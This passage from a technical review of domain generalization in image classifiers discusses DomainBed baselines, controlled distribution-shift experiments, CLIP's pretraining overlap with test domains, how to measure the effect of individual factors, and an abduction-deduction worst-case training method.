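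DomainBed tests disentanglement only indirectly. None of its 14 methods trains a decoder, and most of the specialised ones try to remove domain information from the features or make the classifier insensitive to it. Many are also equivalent to ordinary training when one of their weights is zero, so it isn't surprising that they rarely do much worse than it.

Changing the network had a larger effect than changing the method. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points on average. Standard image edits, such as random crops and colour changes, added only 0.5 points on average, but their effect varied widely with the type of image. With the larger network, the edits raised accuracy by 4.6 points on wildlife photographs and lowered it by 1.2 on household and office objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such edits as "feature removal",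 because a classifier trained with them learns to ignore whatever they change. That helps if the changed property is also what differs between domains.

Later work mostly confirmed how strong ordinary training is. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) compared seven pretrained models and five training methods, and found ordinary training with image edits very hard to beat when the pretrained model suited the task. *ERM++* (2023) improved the tuning of ordinary training until it outperformed all the recent specialised methods in the paper's DomainBed comparison. But some newer methods do better in particular comparisons. In the PACS results of *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, ordinary training scores 83.8%, CORAL 83.5% and a newer method, SAGM, 86.4%.

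### Shifts in known factors

The domains in PACS differ in ways that nobody has listed, so a failure there is hard to explain. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) instead used datasets with known attributes and created the shifts themselves. They assume that a shift changes how often each combination of attributes occurs, but not what images with given attributes look like.

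For each of six datasets, they chose one attribute as the label and another as the variation, such as shape and colour. In the training data, they linked the two attributes, made some values of the variation rare, or left some values out. In the test data, all combinations were equally common. They compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models.

To generate data, they trained CycleGAN, an image translator, to change the variation attribute and keep the rest of the image. Writing *a* for the list of attributes, the classifier's training data then follow the mixture

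*p*_aug(*x*, *a*) = (1 − α) *p*_reweight(*x*, *a*) + α *p̂*(*x* | *a*) *p*(*a*)

where α is the share of generated images, *p̂* is the generator, and *p*_reweight is the original data with rare combinations drawn more often. To test whether better codes help, they used a β-VAE and five methods, including IRM, CORAL and DANN, that look for features unaffected by the variation.

Generated data worked best when label and variation were linked. When some values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet worked best. When values were missing, pretraining and standard image edits were the most consistent. The β-VAE and the methods that look for features unaffected by the variation helped little, if at all, though DANN did well in some cases.

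The results for generated data make sense, because when two attributes are linked, every value still occurs in training and CycleGAN only has to recombine them. It can't learn to draw a colour that is missing from its training data. The comparison with the β-VAE is less informative about disentanglement itself, because CycleGAN received the value of the variation attribute and the β-VAE received no labels. Locatello and colleagues had already shown that a method without labels can't be relied on to find the factors. A perfectly separated content code might have done much better.

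No method was best in every test. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but harmful on the tissue images of Camelyon17, where colour may carry diagnostic information. Results also depended on which attribute was used as the label. On dSprites, every method predicted the colour of unfamiliar shapes almost perfectly, but predicting shape was harder when the colour was unfamiliar.

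Wiles and colleagues report progress over ordinary training. This seems to contradict DomainBed, mostly because the two studies use different baselines. Wiles and colleagues count pretraining and image edits as methods to compare, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used both with every method, including ordinary training, on all datasets except the digit ones.

### Test domains in the pretraining data

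Many recent methods start from CLIP, which learned to match images with texts from hundreds of millions of web pages. CLIP recognises sketches and paintings far better than older networks. This may be because it learned to generalise from photographs to drawings, or simply because its training data included many drawings.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these explanations by controlling the training data. Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of test images from a web collection and found that CLIP still did well. But the remaining images included at least 11 million sketches, paintings and similar pictures, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues call renditions. Even a sketch that isn't a near-copy of a test image shows the model what sketches look like.

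They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that distinguish natural images from renditions. They kept only images that the classifiers could assign with 98% precision, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
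|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Since the three sets are equally large, the amount of data can't explain the difference. The model trained only on natural images still recognised 22% of renditions, so some learning transfers from photographs to drawings. But when the researchers removed misplaced photographs from the rendition tests, its accuracy fell to 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on the random sample. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the loss to persist in larger sets.

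Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked at individual test images instead. Before any further training, they measured how well CLIP's code for an image matched its code for the correct label, using the cosine between the two:

score = *f*_I(image) · *f*_T(label) / (‖*f*_I(image)‖ ‖*f*_T(label)‖)

This score predicted whether a method would classify the image correctly after training on the other domains. Accuracy was close to zero for some low-scoring images and nearly perfect for high-scoring ones. Visual similarity to the nearest image in a large web collection was a weaker predictor.

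They used the score to divide five DomainBed datasets into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" images. All the methods they tested did poorly on the second group, and a recent method, CLIPood, did slightly worse there than a combination of two older ones. On the first group, some methods beat a model trained on the test domain. The group names are a little misleading, because the score doesn't establish whether similar images were in the pretraining data. A low score could also mean that an image is blurred or mislabeled.

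A domain left out of training may not be new to a network that was pretrained on other data. In the rotated digits experiments, researchers train small networks from scratch, so a left-out angle really is absent, apart from the natural slant of the handwriting. Most networks tested on PACS have already learned from more than a million ImageNet images, mostly photographs, so leaving out the PACS photographs removes photographs only from the last stage of training. This may partly explain why ordinary training in DomainBed scored 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches, though photographs may also be easier to classify. CLIP's training data probably included images similar to those in all four PACS domains.

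A domain is therefore unseen only relative to a stated set of training data, including the pretraining data. A benchmark score can still measure how well a model recognises sketches, but not how well it will handle scans from a new kind of machine, which may not be on the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) proposes harder tests for CLIP for this reason. It also warns that forcing CLIP's features to be the same in every domain could erase useful knowledge from pretraining.

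Removing domain information may not be necessary for robustness. *Feature contamination* (2024) found that a straight boundary could easily separate the training domains of PACS from the test domain in CLIP's features, while ordinary training mixed them together. Suppose a classifier scores an image by *w* · *z*, where *z* is the list of features, and the domain moves *z* along a direction *d*. If *w* · *d* = 0, the domain has no effect on the score, even if the domain is easy to identify from *z*. Zhang and colleagues offered as evidence for DDG that its features reveal little about the domain, but by this argument that property is neither necessary for robustness nor enough to establish it.

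### Measuring the effect of one factor

If generated data improve a classifier, a developer would like to know which variation helped. A clean experiment needs three versions of the same training set:

- **Original:** the images as they are.
- **Rebuilt:** every image after encoding and decoding, with no factor changed.
- **Edited:** the same, but with a new random value for factor *k* in every image.

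The number of images, the labels, the network and the length of training all stay the same. With *A* for accuracy on the new domain, the effect of factor *k* is

Δₖ = *A*(edited along *k*) − *A*(rebuilt)

The difference between *A*(rebuilt) and *A*(original) shows the effect of the generator itself, which may, for example, blur fine detail. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds shows whether Δₖ is larger than chance differences between runs.

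Factors should also be tested in pairs, because their effects may not be additive. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiment with rendered objects, for example, crops and colour distortion worked far better together than either did alone.

Leakage biases the estimate. Suppose small effects add up, that one unit of variation in factor *j* is worth β*ⱼ* points of accuracy, and that editing factor *k* also varies factor *j* by *m*ⱼₖ units. The experiment then measures

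Δₖ = βₖ + Σ *m*ⱼₖβ*ⱼ*, summed over all *j* other than *k*

When a classifier is tested on digits at an unfamiliar angle, training on new colours doesn't help (β = 0), but each unit of variation in angle adds 5 points. If each colour edit also varies the angle by 0.3 units, colour appears to add 1.5 points. Leakage into content usually makes a factor look less useful than it is. When an edit turns some sevens into ones but keeps the label "seven", the classifier learns from wrong labels, and a useful factor can even look harmful. Researchers can estimate the *m*ⱼₖ with predictors trained on real images, but only for factors they have thought to measure.

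Wiles and colleagues come closest to this design in their CycleGAN experiments. They change one known attribute and compare a network trained with the generated images to one trained without them. They have no rebuilt images for comparison, so the gain includes the effect of anything else CycleGAN changed in the images.

In another experiment, Wiles and colleagues tested standard image edits one at a time, applying each to some images at random. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D and on wildlife photographs. These edits use fixed formulas instead of a generator, so they avoid generator errors. But one edit can change several factors at once, as inversion does with the colours of the object, wall and floor. The results are also given as deviations from a mean, which makes it easier to rank the edits than to tell how much each improves on no editing.

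Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment has a proper control and a fixed number of images, and it changes mainly style. But its renditions are real pictures, and people don't draw the same things they photograph, so content changes too. CNS-Bench varies one named shift at a time, but it does so in the test images. DDG's generated images change all the variation together.

### Preparing for the worst case without separating the factors

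Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, ask which new domains are compatible with the training data and look for the classifier with the best worst-case performance across those domains. They do this without trying to recover the factors.

Their example is a panel of people who answer moral questions. The answer *y* depends on the question *x* and on a hidden variable *u*, the person's values, which also influence which questions the person chooses to answer. A prediction then has two parts:

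*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σᵤ *P*(*u* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, *u*)

The first part, abduction, infers who probably answered the question. The second, deduction, predicts what such a person would answer. The data determine only the sum, so many pairs of abduction and deduction fit equally well. Suppose 60% of answers to a question about a risky drug trial are "use the drug", and people care mainly about either outcomes or rules:

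| Explanation | Share who care about outcomes | "Use" among them | "Use" among the others | "Use" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% |

In a new panel where everyone cares about outcomes, explanation A predicts 90% and explanation B predicts 70%. If these were the only possibilities, the safest prediction under log loss would be 70%, because answers are harder to predict when opinion is more divided.

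The method assumes that deduction is the same in every domain and that only abduction changes. It starts from a network's features *w* for an image or text. A matrix *A*ₛ reads the abduction for domain *s* from these features, and a shared matrix *D* reads the deduction. A "transplant" moves the features from domain *s* to domain *t*:

*w*′ = *w* + *L*(*A*ₛᵀ − *A*ₜᵀ)*w*, with *A*ₛᵀ*L* = *A*ₜᵀ*L* = *I* and *D*ᵀ*L* = 0

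Multiplying out gives *A*ₜᵀ*w*′ = *A*ₛᵀ*w* and *D*ᵀ*w*′ = *D*ᵀ*w*. The moved features therefore support the same inference about *u* in the new domain as the original features did in the old one.

Training is a game between two programs, an adversary and a learner. In each round, the adversary searches for a transplant that fits the training data and produces a domain where the current classifier does badly. The learner adds this domain to a collection and adjusts the classifier to reduce its highest loss on any domain in the collection. Training ends when that loss stops changing much, which took at most 13 rounds on Colored MNIST.

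Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that the result is the best possible in the worst case, given unlimited data, perfect searches and several assumptions. The most demanding assumption is closure, which requires every transplanted feature list to belong to some real input in the other domain, even when that domain is unseen. The program can encourage closure among the training domains, but nobody can check it for a domain without data. If closure fails by a small distance ε, the best worst-case loss rises by at most a constant times ε.

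On Colored MNIST, the method scored 76.0% in the third domain, where colour usually indicates the wrong label, while ordinary training, IRM and the other methods from DomainBed scored about 10%. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so a classifier relying on shape could hardly do better. The researchers chose settings using only the training domains, the same rule under which IRM had failed. The game changes only the last layer of a network whose features come from ordinary training, so those features must already have contained information about shape, and the ordinary classifier failed because it relied on colour.

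The size of the abduction part, *r*, must be chosen in advance. On these digits, results stayed good until *r* reached about 113 of the 128 feature dimensions, then collapsed because too few dimensions remained for the deduction part. The researchers calculate that an exact transplant between two training domains and a new one needs at least 4*r* dimensions. This would limit *r* to 32, so the good results at larger values don't follow from the theorem.

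Results on photographs and drawings were less striking. On PACS, the method averaged 84.6%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training and 86.3% for SagNet. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, it averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training and 68.7% for CORAL. Its lead over CORAL is small relative to the variation between runs. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that deduction itself changes on PACS, because an outline that indicates one object in a sketch may indicate another in a photograph.
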